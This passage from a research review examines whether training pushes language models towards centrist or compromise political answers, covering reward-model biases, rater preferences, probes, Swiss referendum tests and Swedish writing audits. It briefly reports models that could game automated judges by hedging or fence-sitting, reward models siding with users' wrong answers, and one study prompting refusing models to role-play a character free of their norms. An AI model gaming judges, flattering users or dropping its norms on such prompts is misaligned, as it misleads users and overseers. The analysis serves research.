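The overall preference is weak, and ties were the most common result in every dataset. In two of the datasets, raters favoured agreement more strongly on contested moral claims, where a preference for agreeing with the user would compete with any preference for the middle position. Community Alignment barely shows the preference, which the researchers attribute partly to how its designers recruited and instructed people. When users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena and −2.3% in Community Alignment.

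Reward models can favour agreement with the user more than these figures suggest. *One Bias After Another* took factual questions that each model judged correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Those questions had correct answers, though, so the rates may not apply to disputes about values.

Some raters may have no settled view to compare answers with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites research in which people asked the same question months apart gave essentially random answers, and it argues that raters judging political neutrality may similarly form a preference on the spot. Purely random votes would pull win rates towards 50% and bring the scores closer together, which would weaken the median answer's advantage. Other raters have firm views and disapprove of an answer for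 including the other side at all, as *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found.

### Do raters reward hedging?

Research on expressed uncertainty mostly suggests that raters prefer confident answers to cautious ones, so a taste for caution probably isn't the common source of hedged answers and compromises.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an open reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies averaged 4.03, those with a confident opening such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and those with a hedge such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. In datasets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters preferred plain statements to both hedged and confident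 ones.

By contrast, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favoured answers with higher numerical confidence scores. They attached the scores at random, and the preference held for both good and bad answers, even when the two answers being compared were otherwise identical.

Newer reward models still penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* retested the model that Zhou and colleagues used, along with four more recent ones, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every language model it tested as a judge, including GPT-4o, also marked down answers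 that expressed uncertainty.

Training can occasionally reward hedging instead. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a safeguard because a model could exploit its automated judge by hedging systematically. Each "possibly" or "appears" beyond an allowance that grows with the description's length cuts the reward by about 10%. So whether training rewards or penalises hedging depends on how the judge works, although most of the evidence shows a penalty.

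These findings are consistent with a preference for middle positions, because a middle position can be stated without hedging, as in "A tax of about $50 is the most reasonable course". If raters punish expressions of doubt but don't mind moderation, training would favour a compromise stated with confidence, which describes golden mean bias well. Most of these experiments also used questions with correct answers, where doubt suggests that the assistant may not know the answer. Doubt may seem more appropriate on a contested question.

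Movva, Milli and colleagues provide better evidence on contested questions in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026). They removed questions with objectively correct answers from seven preference datasets and used a neural network to find how paired answers differed. They then estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to win. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points. In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances had almost no effect.

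The results from PRISM are the most relevant, because its participants discussed subjects such as abortion and religion with various models. Participants favoured a neutral, non-partisan tone by 9 points. They disliked answers that asserted definitive opinions by 8 points, and answers that declined to give an opinion by 14. A compromise would suit these preferences well, because it gives a view without sounding partisan. But so would an answer that set out several viewpoints in detail, or one that calmly reported the weight of evidence. Movva and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, and their estimates are correlations.

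What people say they want can also differ from what they reward. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the reasons that raters gave for their choices in another dataset, HelpSteer 2. Directness came up in 14.2% of the records and fairness in 0.7%. When PRISM's participants described in general terms what they wanted from AI, directness came up in 8.3% and fairness in 11.5%. Ordinary questions seldom involve fairness, which probably explains much of the difference. For the same reason, raters' choices on everyday questions may teach a reward model little about how to handle political ones.

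Besides using raters to shape political answers, developers write down traits they want an assistant to have and use automated judges whose instructions they can control. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the judge sees a left-wing answer and a right-wing answer to the same request and places the assistant's answer on a scale between them, with "balanced" at the midpoint. The researchers saw that a model might exploit this scale with "fence-sitting responses", so the judge also gives a helpfulness score for reaching a genuine conclusion. That score guards against evasion but does less to prevent golden mean bias, because a confident recommendation of the policy halfway between the two sides could earn full marks on both scales.

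## Experiments on what training does to political answers

### Rewarding balance on purpose

Some developers deliberately train for balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives seven examples of character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. The post appeared at a time of political pressure, after President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). The training began well before the order.

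Two of the traits mainly reward Claude for describing views fairly. They have Claude explain different perspectives with nuance instead of defending only liberal or conservative positions, and acknowledge traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views. Two others discourage persuasion, such as writing propaganda or pushing people to change their minds. The remaining three reward Claude for not taking a position. They have Claude avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree, give information instead of personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

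Of the seven traits, the one about not being identifiable as conservative or liberal is the most likely to encourage golden mean bias, because it concerns how an answer looks rather than whether it is right. If a user asks for the best carbon tax, recommending $0 or $100 a tonne might mark Claude as conservative or liberal, whatever the evidence, while recommending $50 might not. But a fair summary of the arguments would also satisfy this trait, and would fit the trait about withholding opinions better than any recommendation. Together, the traits therefore encourage Claude to describe the arguments rather than recommend a compromise, unless the user insists on a single figure.

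Anthropic considered training for centrism and rejected it. *Claude's Character* (2024) argues that a model with "middle" views would still have "a single political and moral view of the world", even if people don't usually call that view extreme. The company also objected to training a model to say that it has no opinions, since that would make it seem more objective than it is. A model can withhold an opinion without denying that it has one, but an answer that hides every sign of a leaning can give the same false impression.

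To train a trait, Anthropic has Claude write questions relevant to it, answer each one several times, and rank the answers by how well they fit the trait. A reward model then learns from those rankings. People don't rank the answers, so there is no median rater for the result to follow, and the wording of the traits matters more. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is now the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Anthropic's published scores for even-handedness can't isolate the effect of the traits, because they describe finished models that also received written instructions to be balanced.

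### Balanced answers from a model that still recognises partisanship

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base version has learned only to predict text. The Instruct version has also had preference training and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Tam measured partisan content with a probe. Each layer of a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, and a probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the text from those numbers. Tam's probe predicted the party of a tweet's author from the Instruct model's numbers for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, it would score the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. The average score was −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican tweets.

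Tam then gave both versions 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and applied the probe. The prompts covered contested policies, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking.

| Probe score on the 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.5 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

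The Instruct model's scores fell in a much narrower band than the base model's, and its text was more even-handed. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" before listing arguments.

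The clustering near 0.169 doesn't mean that training gave the model mildly Republican views. If the score measured views, the model would be more Republican than the average Republican tweet, and its text plainly is not. Tam broke the score down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. Five features that tracked recognisable partisan arguments were inactive on all 84 prompts. The feature that contributed most responded to formal writing with numbered points and cited sources, a style apparently more common in Republicans' tweets. About two thirds of the score was a constant, which Tam attributes to the average position of all the tweets. That average can't fully explain the constant, because the constant is 0.114 and the average must lie between −0.086 and 0.080.

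A probe can show that a model represents a distinction, but not that the model uses the distinction when it writes or holds a view. Even a neutral political scientist can tell a Republican's tweet from a Democrat's. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers alter its internal numbers and see whether the text changes. Tam did this on 12 prompts. Adding the feature for attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing their aims.

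Tam concludes that training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's output without removing it. The probe is good evidence that the tuned model still represents partisan differences. But in earlier experiments, pushing the Instruct model along the probe's whole partisan direction reversed some of its stances, so training probably only weakened the connection. It is less clear that the structure survived intact from the base model, because Tam had no probe fitted to that model and warns against reading its scores as partisan positions.

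Some of the change may have little to do with politics. The base model continues documents, so it finished a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice. Tuning trains it to answer questions instead. As a control, Tam asked both versions about the best way to cook a steak and found their advice similar. But the base model recommended searing the steak and finishing it in the oven, while the Instruct model began by calling the choice "a matter of personal preference", so tuning may have taught a general reluctance to commit. The political answers in Tam's examples described issues or listed perspectives without recommending a position between them.

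### A grading scale with balance at the midpoint

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes an attempt to train Qwen3-14B, an open model, to treat matched subjects alike. For example, the model should not criticise Christianity at length but refuse to criticise Islam. The researchers used about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and the reward favoured direct answers with specific evidence.

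The other half of the prompts consisted only of "Tell me about" followed by a disputed topic. For each topic, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written two anchor texts, one while playing a covert left-wing activist and one while playing a right-wing equivalent. The reward was an automated judge's score for balance between the anchors, multiplied by its score for the conclusion.

| Where the judge places the answer | Reward with an empty conclusion | Reward with a genuine conclusion |
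|---|---|---|
| Balanced between the anchors | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat left or right | 2 | 6 |
| As slanted as an anchor | 1 | 3 |

A substantive answer with a mild slant thus earns more than a balanced one that avoids a verdict.

The researchers tested the trained model on 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Training raised the model's score for even treatment from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Written instructions were less effective. Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for even treatment from 39.3% to 50.8%, but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%.

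The scale could reward the midpoint for its own sake, because nothing ties the midpoint to the evidence. If the right-wing anchor on carbon taxes became more extreme, the "balanced" point would move to the right even if no fact about the climate had changed. The researchers acknowledge that a model would inherit any asymmetry in the anchors as its definition of balance. They audited four models as possible sources of anchors and found that more than half of GPT-5.5's pairs barely differed. The audit checked whether the two texts in a pair leaned in the requested directions and differed clearly, but not whether they were equally far from the evidence.

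The design does include some protection, because the judge's list of biases includes false balance and the instructions for judging helpfulness give "the truth likely lies somewhere in between" as part of an example of an unhelpful answer. However, the helpfulness instructions apply only to prompts that ask for one side's case, where a compromise would not answer the request. Some of the "Tell me about" prompts, such as one on the politician Nancy Pelosi, offer no halfway policy to recommend, so the risk is greatest on questions of degree.

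After training, the model's policy choices did move towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Donald Trump 9.7. The researchers had it choose between pairs of US policy proposals, which the training prompts had not asked it to do. They note that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus. A choice between two proposals has no middle option, so the shift may only mean that the model picked right-wing proposals more often. Training two copies with different anchors and comparing their recommendations would be a more direct test for golden mean bias.

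### Other comparisons before and after tuning

Other studies find different effects of tuning, partly because they measure different things. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to respond to politicians' social media posts with "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". Tuned versions chose "neutral" more often than base versions (22.1% against 3.1% for Gemma, 11.4% against 0% for Llama, and 16.2% against 5.1% for Qwen). A neutral response to a post takes neither side, which is not the same as preferring a compromise.

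When the only options are yes and no, tuning can make answers more decisive even as their average moves closer to the middle. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the larger of two Llama models had an average 55.2% chance of answering yes to policy questions before tuning and 50.4% after. The standard deviation rose from 9 to 41 percentage points, so the tuned model answered individual questions much more firmly, but its yes and no answers happened to cancel out in the average.

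In several comparisons, models moved left after tuning. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier research, largely about the United States, in which tuned models leaned further left than their base versions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* cites work by Potter and colleagues in which models' preference for Biden over Trump was stronger after tuning. Preference training could produce this pattern if the median rater leaned left, but a general pull towards the political centre would not.

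Some measures of political lean also count balance as left-wing. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put models through political role-play and had other models score the answers from −100 (right) to 100 (left). A deliberately balanced control text scored 15.5. One trait that counts towards the left is "nuanced pragmatism", meaning weighing competing values and practical consequences instead of following absolutes. A model that learned to take the middle position could therefore appear to move left. Khetan and Khetan report nearly equal scores for a base and a tuned version of Qwen, 25.71 and 26.10, but the model names in another table suggest that these may have been two releases of a tuned model.

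Tuning may also shift a model's political answers for reasons other than the opinions in the training data. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on this popular political questionnaire, but the political content of the data made no distinct difference.

### Separating preference training from imitation

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that the content of the training data did affect models' answers when they trained models directly on opinions. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and built eleven datasets that ranged from only one group's answers to only the other's. If one group supplied most of the answers in a dataset, the model sided with that group on an even larger share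 of the questions covered in training.

The effect depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, produced some of the stronger exaggerations. When a model already leaned towards one group, DPO on balanced data did not remove most of that lean. Models that started without a lean and trained on balanced data generally agreed with each group about equally often. Such a model sides with Democrats on some questions and Republicans on others, so it has not necessarily learned to compromise.

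*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of preference training, because it measured models before and after each training stage. The models answered 550 questions about values, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI assistants, raised one small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning on another dataset, Alpaca, raised it by only 1 point. The researchers think the WildChat models learned the neutral, refusal-like style of GPT-3.5, which had written the answers in WildChat.

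Preference training then made answers less neutral. The table shows the change in the probability of a neutral answer, in percentage points, under PPO, DPO and SimPO. Of these, only PPO uses a reward model.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Nearly all of the lost neutrality became support under PPO and SimPO, but under DPO most of it became opposition on immigration and climate change. Bhatia and colleagues consider these changes small. They attribute this to standard datasets, where the chosen and rejected answers usually express similar values, so a model can learn little about values from them. Preference training had more effect when they used pairs they had built to differ clearly in values.

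A model can therefore acquire a neutral style by imitation, even if no rater prefers neutrality. But a fall in neutral answers could hide a rise in compromises, because a classifier might count "a tax of about $50 is the most reasonable course" as support for climate action. None of these studies isolates preference training as the cause of a preference for middle positions. To do so, researchers would need to give a model the shifted-options test immediately before and after preference training. Bhatia and colleagues saved versions of their models throughout training, so their method would suit this experiment well.

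## Tests that force a model to choose

Most research on the political lean of language models uses forced-choice tests, because fixed answers are easy to count and to compare with those of voters or politicians. But a test that offers only "agree" and "disagree" can't reveal a preference for the middle, and adding a middle option doesn't show why a model chooses it.

### The usual finding is a lean to the left

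The Political Compass Test asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with 62 statements, then places them on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight open models in 14 languages, with hundreds of variations in wording and layout, and found that the larger models leaned left and libertarian. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 96.3% of models landed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

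Other questionnaires give similar results. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) put questions from American opinion surveys to 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, and most leaned left or centre-left. The lean depends on the subject. Barmettler cites a study by Ceron and colleagues in which models were left-wing on welfare and the environment but right-wing on law and order.

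The main objection to these tests is that they press a model to take a side it would not otherwise take. Peng and colleagues ended their prompt by insisting on one of the listed options. If a model refused, they used a second prompt that told it to play a character free of its usual norms. Some models still resist such tests. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*. In written answers, a length limit can also push a model towards one side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication of a Washington Post test, found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in about 80% of answers under the newspaper's instructions, which included a 30-word limit, and in 62% without the limit.

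Many models avoid choosing when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and the share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Forcing those models to choose would have made them look much more decisive than they were.

But a forced answer can still reveal a real lean. A model that declines when it can but picks the left-wing option every time someone insists has a lean that most users may never see. Adding a neutral option may not change the direction of that lean much, either. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested models for stereotypes about social groups. One model chose "prefer not to answer" more than 90% of the time on two of the five tests, yet across the models, adding that option rarely shifted the measured preference by more than 5 percentage points.

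### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

Barmettler tested whether models still lean left when they vote on actual laws. The study began with Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. Respondents answer "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no" to proposals such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler compared 66 models' answers to 67 questions with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house.

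Nine leading models had to vote yes or no on 48 national referendums from March 2021 to March 2026. In the main version of the test, they read only the official summary in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums, which left eight models.

For each model, Barmettler calculated the correlation between a party's position on the left-right scale and the model's agreement with it. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell at every step to the right. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and it was higher on the referendums for all eight models. Models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party, Die Mitte, on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

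The correlation of +0.34 does not itself show a peak in the centre, since a symmetrical peak would give zero. Better evidence for a peak is that five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party. Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals, the next party to the left of the Centre. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its position on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

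Barmettler concludes that models endorse progressive principles but behave like "cautious civil servants" when they face concrete trade-offs. This contrast is less sharp than Barmettler suggests, because a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is already a fairly concrete policy.

Agreement with a centre party also differs from golden mean bias, because a referendum offers only two options and neither is in the middle. A "no" vote keeps the current law, which may be close to the left's position on one issue and to the right's on another.

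Grok and Mistral usually voted to keep the current law. Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals (6.2%) and Mistral on eight (16.7%). Grok rejected 21 of the 23 proposals for progressive change and 16 of the 17 for conservative change, which suggests an aversion to change rather than a lean to either side. Mistral's pattern was similar.

Rejecting almost every proposal could by itself make a model look less left-wing, because left-wing parties recommend "yes" to change more often than others do. Aversion to change is a good explanation of Grok's and Mistral's results, but a doubtful one for the other six models, which approved between 45% and 65% of the proposals.

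### Other explanations for the centrist votes

Even Grok and Mistral may have been reacting to the form of the question rather than to the prospect of change. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models legal texts and rephrased questions such as "valid or void?" as "is this clause valid?" In English, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%.

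Braun concludes that the models favoured the word "no" regardless of its meaning. The counts are at least as consistent with the models tending to reject whatever claim the question contained. When Braun asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a model had to answer "yes" to reject the claim. One Llama model still rejected 2,004 of 3,394 claims, up from 479 when it chose between two labels. The other four models also rejected more claims than they did with labels.

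On a Swiss ballot, either habit would produce "no" votes. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether Switzerland should keep its current law. A model that dislikes change would answer "yes", while one that favours the word "no", or rejects every claim, would answer "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that the verdict, the answer word and its printed position coincide in a yes-or-no question, so one reversed question would not separate all the possibilities. Braun's results may not apply to Barmettler's main test, which was in German, because Braun found no clear pattern in German.

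Models mostly vote "yes" in some settings. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting* (2026) covers 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and that China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported. GPT-5 supported 96.1% of them, Gemini 83.4% and Claude Sonnet 65.2%. Claude abstained on 30%, and GPT-5 on under 3%. The study suggests that broad support for a resolution's aims, such as reducing poverty, can outweigh doubts about the details. This fits Barmettler's distinction between principles and policies, although the three models did not include Grok or Mistral.

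#### The change of answer scale

The questionnaire gave partial credit for near-misses, and the referendums did not. Smartvote's answers count as 0, 25, 75 and 100, and Barmettler's formula for agreement on a question is

agreement = 100 × (1 − (difference / 100)²).

"Rather yes" and "rather no" are 50 points apart, so they count as 75% agreement, but the same mild disagreement counts as zero agreement on a ballot.

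Barmettler accepts that this lowers agreement on the referendums but argues that it cannot reverse the direction of the lean. In principle, it can. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to three questions. A left-wing party answers "rather no", "rather no" and "rather yes", and a centre party answers "no", "yes" and "yes".

| Scoring | Agreement with the left-wing party | Agreement with the centre party |
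|---|---|---|
| Four answers with partial credit | 83% | 77% |
| Yes or no only | 33% | 67% |

The party closest to the model changes, although all the answers stay the same. Barmettler has published the data, so other researchers can check whether this happened in Switzerland by scoring the questionnaire as plain yes or no. Even after rescoring, the two tests would cover different policies, and one would compare models with individual politicians while the other would compare them with official party recommendations.

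#### Remembering the results

Models may also have remembered how the referendums turned out. GPT-5.4 matched the result in 47 of 48 votes, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side had 55% or less. Someone tossing a coin would do that well on the 13 close votes about once in 585 attempts. A model that shared the Swiss public's views would also beat a coin, but such a high score on close votes suggests memory more than political judgment.

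Barmettler tested for this by comparing votes held before and after each model's release, and found no significant difference. The comparison is weak because Command A and Llama each had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the later score by 12.5 points. Command A matched 80% of earlier results and 75% of later ones, and Llama matched 75% and 62.5%. Both models also scored much lower overall than GPT-5.4, the model most suspected of remembering the results.

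Barmettler argues that memory could not explain the move to the centre anyway, because a model can know who won without knowing what each party recommended. But if the Centre usually backs the winning side, a model that repeats the results will usually agree with the Centre. GPT-5.4 matched all but one result, so it agrees with any party about as often as that party backed the winning side. This would be true even if GPT-5.4 had judged every proposal on its merits.

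Barmettler doesn't report how often the Centre won, but DeepSeek's votes set rough limits. DeepSeek agreed with the Centre on 88.4% of the votes for which the party made a recommendation, and matched 69.6% of the results. Together, these figures imply that the Centre backed the winning side in 56% to 86% of those votes. If the true figure is near 86%, a model that simply remembered every result could look strongly centrist.

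It cannot have done so for DeepSeek, which matched only five of the 13 close results and still sided with the Centre far more often than with the winners. DeepSeek did agree with the Swiss government's recommendation on 89.1% of votes, almost the same rate as with the Centre. Barmettler reads this as centrism rather than deference to authority, but either would produce near-identical rates. The government also wrote the summaries that the models read.

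The referendum results are therefore good evidence that a model's left-wing score on a questionnaire does not reliably predict how it will vote on specific laws. They are weaker evidence that models hold centrist views, and they can't show that any model chose a position because it was in the middle.

### How inconsistency can look like centrism

Random answers tend to average out to the middle of a political scale. Suppose a model has a left-wing view but answers at random on a share *q* of yes-or-no questions. On those it will agree with any party half the time, so its overall agreement becomes

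(1 − *q*) × original agreement + *q* × 50%.

Suppose a model agrees with a left-wing party 80% of the time and a right-wing party 30% of the time. If it then answered half the questions at random, those figures would change to 65% and 40%. The model would look more moderate, although its views had not changed.

Randomness narrows the gaps between parties but does not, on average, change their order. It could have weakened the left-wing lean on the Swiss referendums, but it is unlikely to have produced a 22-point preference for the Centre. Some of the models did answer inconsistently. Barmettler repeated each referendum question in Switzerland's four national languages, with these results.

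| Model | Voted yes in German | Range of yes votes across four languages | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 46–48% | 97.9% |
| Claude | 50% | 46–50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen | 45% | 45–52% | 83.3% |
| Grok | 6% | 6–17% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek | 54% | 54–60% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 40–54% | 77.1% |
| Llama | 65% | 54–94% | 58.3% |
| Mistral | 17% | 17–82% | 50.0% |

Mistral opposed most proposals in German and supported most in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Llama voted yes on 94% of proposals in Italian. Averaging a model's answers across languages could make it look moderate even if it strongly favoured change in one language and strongly opposed it in another. Grok's yes votes also rose from 6% to 25% when it was given the full arguments on both sides.

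*Navigating the digital spectrum* measures how much of a central score comes from this kind of inconsistency. The researchers worked out the Political Compass Test's hidden scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers. On a scale from −10 to 10, random answers average zero on both axes, and a single random attempt typically scores within about 2 points of zero on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about +4.4 towards authoritarianism rather than near the centre, so the researchers varied the order of the options and averaged the results.

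They then checked whether each individual answer was strong or mild, and whether it pointed towards the left or libertarian side. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, gave strong answers to 79% of the economic questions, but half of its answers pointed left, as chance would predict, so they cancelled out in the average. The largest Gemma model leaned clearly left on economic questions, with 71% of its answers pointing that way and 29% pointing right.

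When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to be a centrist, the share of its economic answers that were strong fell from 61% to 21%, but the share that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. On social questions, the share that leaned libertarian hardly changed. The model mostly kept the same opinions and expressed them more mildly. Telling a model to be moderate can therefore move its score closer to the centre without making it favour compromise policies.

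*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested models on disputes that divide people within the same political camp. One is nuclear power, which France still uses and Germany has abandoned. Another is sex work, which is legal and regulated in New Zealand, while Sweden punishes buyers. The models answered on a five-point scale from support for one position to support for the other, with indifference in the middle.

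Both large and small models rarely declared themselves neutral, and they often contradicted themselves. Combining their contradictory answers into a single left-right score might have made many of them seem moderate, even though they rarely chose the middle. But where they did take positions, they agreed closely with each other, which would be unlikely if their answers were all random.

Nikolaev's results count against the idea that models habitually stay neutral when they have to choose. They are less informative about golden mean bias, because the midpoint of the scale means indifference between the two positions. A model that favoured a compromise, such as keeping half of a country's nuclear plants, would have no obvious option to select.

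### Experiments that add a middle option

People choose the middle answer on a survey for various reasons, such as being undecided or not wanting to reveal an opinion, according to research cited in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* Johns found that offering a middle answer made surveys more accurate on subjects where many people were truly neutral, but less accurate on polarising ones.

The term "central tendency bias" can also mislead. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of how well models simulate people's attitudes to retirement, uses it for answers that cluster on the most common response. That response may be at one end of the scale, so a model could have this bias without preferring the middle.

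Experiments on the compromise effect are more relevant, because they change which option is in the middle. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes a well-known example from Tversky and Simonson. People chose between a cheap, basic camera and a better one at a medium price, and about half picked each. When the researchers added an expensive, high-quality camera, about half still picked the medium one, and the rest split between the other two. The odds of choosing the medium camera over the cheap one doubled, although neither camera had changed.

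A person or model that adds up an option's advantages need not show the compromise effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that a choice rule based on how options rank on each attribute cannot produce it. For example, suppose a carbon tax of $0 is best for household bills, one of $100 is best for the climate, and one of $50 comes second on both. First place earns two points, second place one and last place none. If bills have a weight of *w* and the climate 1 − *w*, the $0, $100 and $50 taxes score 2*w*, 2(1 − *w*) and 1. The $50 tax can't beat both rivals, because *w* would have to be both below and above one half. A chooser who prefers $50 must therefore value something else, such as balance or avoiding the worst outcome on either attribute.

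Some models seem to favour balance. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* reports a strong compromise effect in GPT-4. When each job candidate was better than the others in some respect, the model favoured the one with the most balanced qualifications. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models.

Choi and colleagues tested newer models on moral dilemmas and shuffled the options, so the order of the options is unlikely to explain the results. GPT-5 chose 70% of its own compromises but 32% of those written by people. A preference for its own work can't fully explain this gap, because the other models also chose GPT-5's compromises about twice as often as those written by people. It may contribute, though, since models often prefer their own work. In *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to measure models' values, every model eligible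 for the comparison preferred its own generated answer.

The models' preference for compromise also depended on the subject. Both people and models rarely chose the compromise in dilemmas about safety and security where the model was advising someone. A model that automatically favoured the middle would not make this exception. But the experiment does not rule out a weaker bias, because the researchers never moved the two original options to see whether the preferred compromise moved with them.

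None of these experiments covers political questions. Researchers have tested the compromise effect in choices between job candidates, and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested it with simulated shoppers, but a model that prefers a balanced candidate may not prefer a middle position on tax. Models' preferences often don't carry over even from one way of asking about values to another. In *STONIC*, how strongly a model endorsed individual values predicted its choices between conflicting values in only 10 of 35 configurations.

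## Audits of what models write

People usually ask an assistant for an essay, a summary or a social media post, and rarely give it a questionnaire. In these texts, a model can argue both sides of a question that a test would make it answer "yes" or "no". Researchers who audit such writing collect thousands of texts and usually have another model give each one a label or a number. Much of what the audits report about the political middle depends on the scoring method.

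### Sweden's 2026 election

For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology took 97 proposals from three Swedish voting guides, such as introducing an aviation tax, and added ten issues of its own. The researchers combined the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, including policy briefs, speeches and Instagram captions. They wrote three versions of each request, presenting the issue neutrally, as a good idea or as a bad idea. In the summer of 2026, they sent every version in Swedish to six models, for a total of 148,302 requests.

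Chalmers University of Technology (2026) announced the results under the headline *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, said the chatbots often landed near the centre of Swedish politics.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into six classes: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The researchers had set aside 540 texts for human review but had not finished it when they published, so the classifier's error rate on Swedish texts was unknown. The table gives the number of issues on which at least half of a model's texts fell into a single class when the wording was neutral.

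| Model | In favour | Neutral or ambivalent | Against | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21 | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 11 | 0 | 58 |
| Gemini | 27 | 43 | 0 | 37 |
| Mistral | 31 | 22 | 0 | 54 |
| GPT | 7 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| Grok | 50 | 9 | 0 | 48 |

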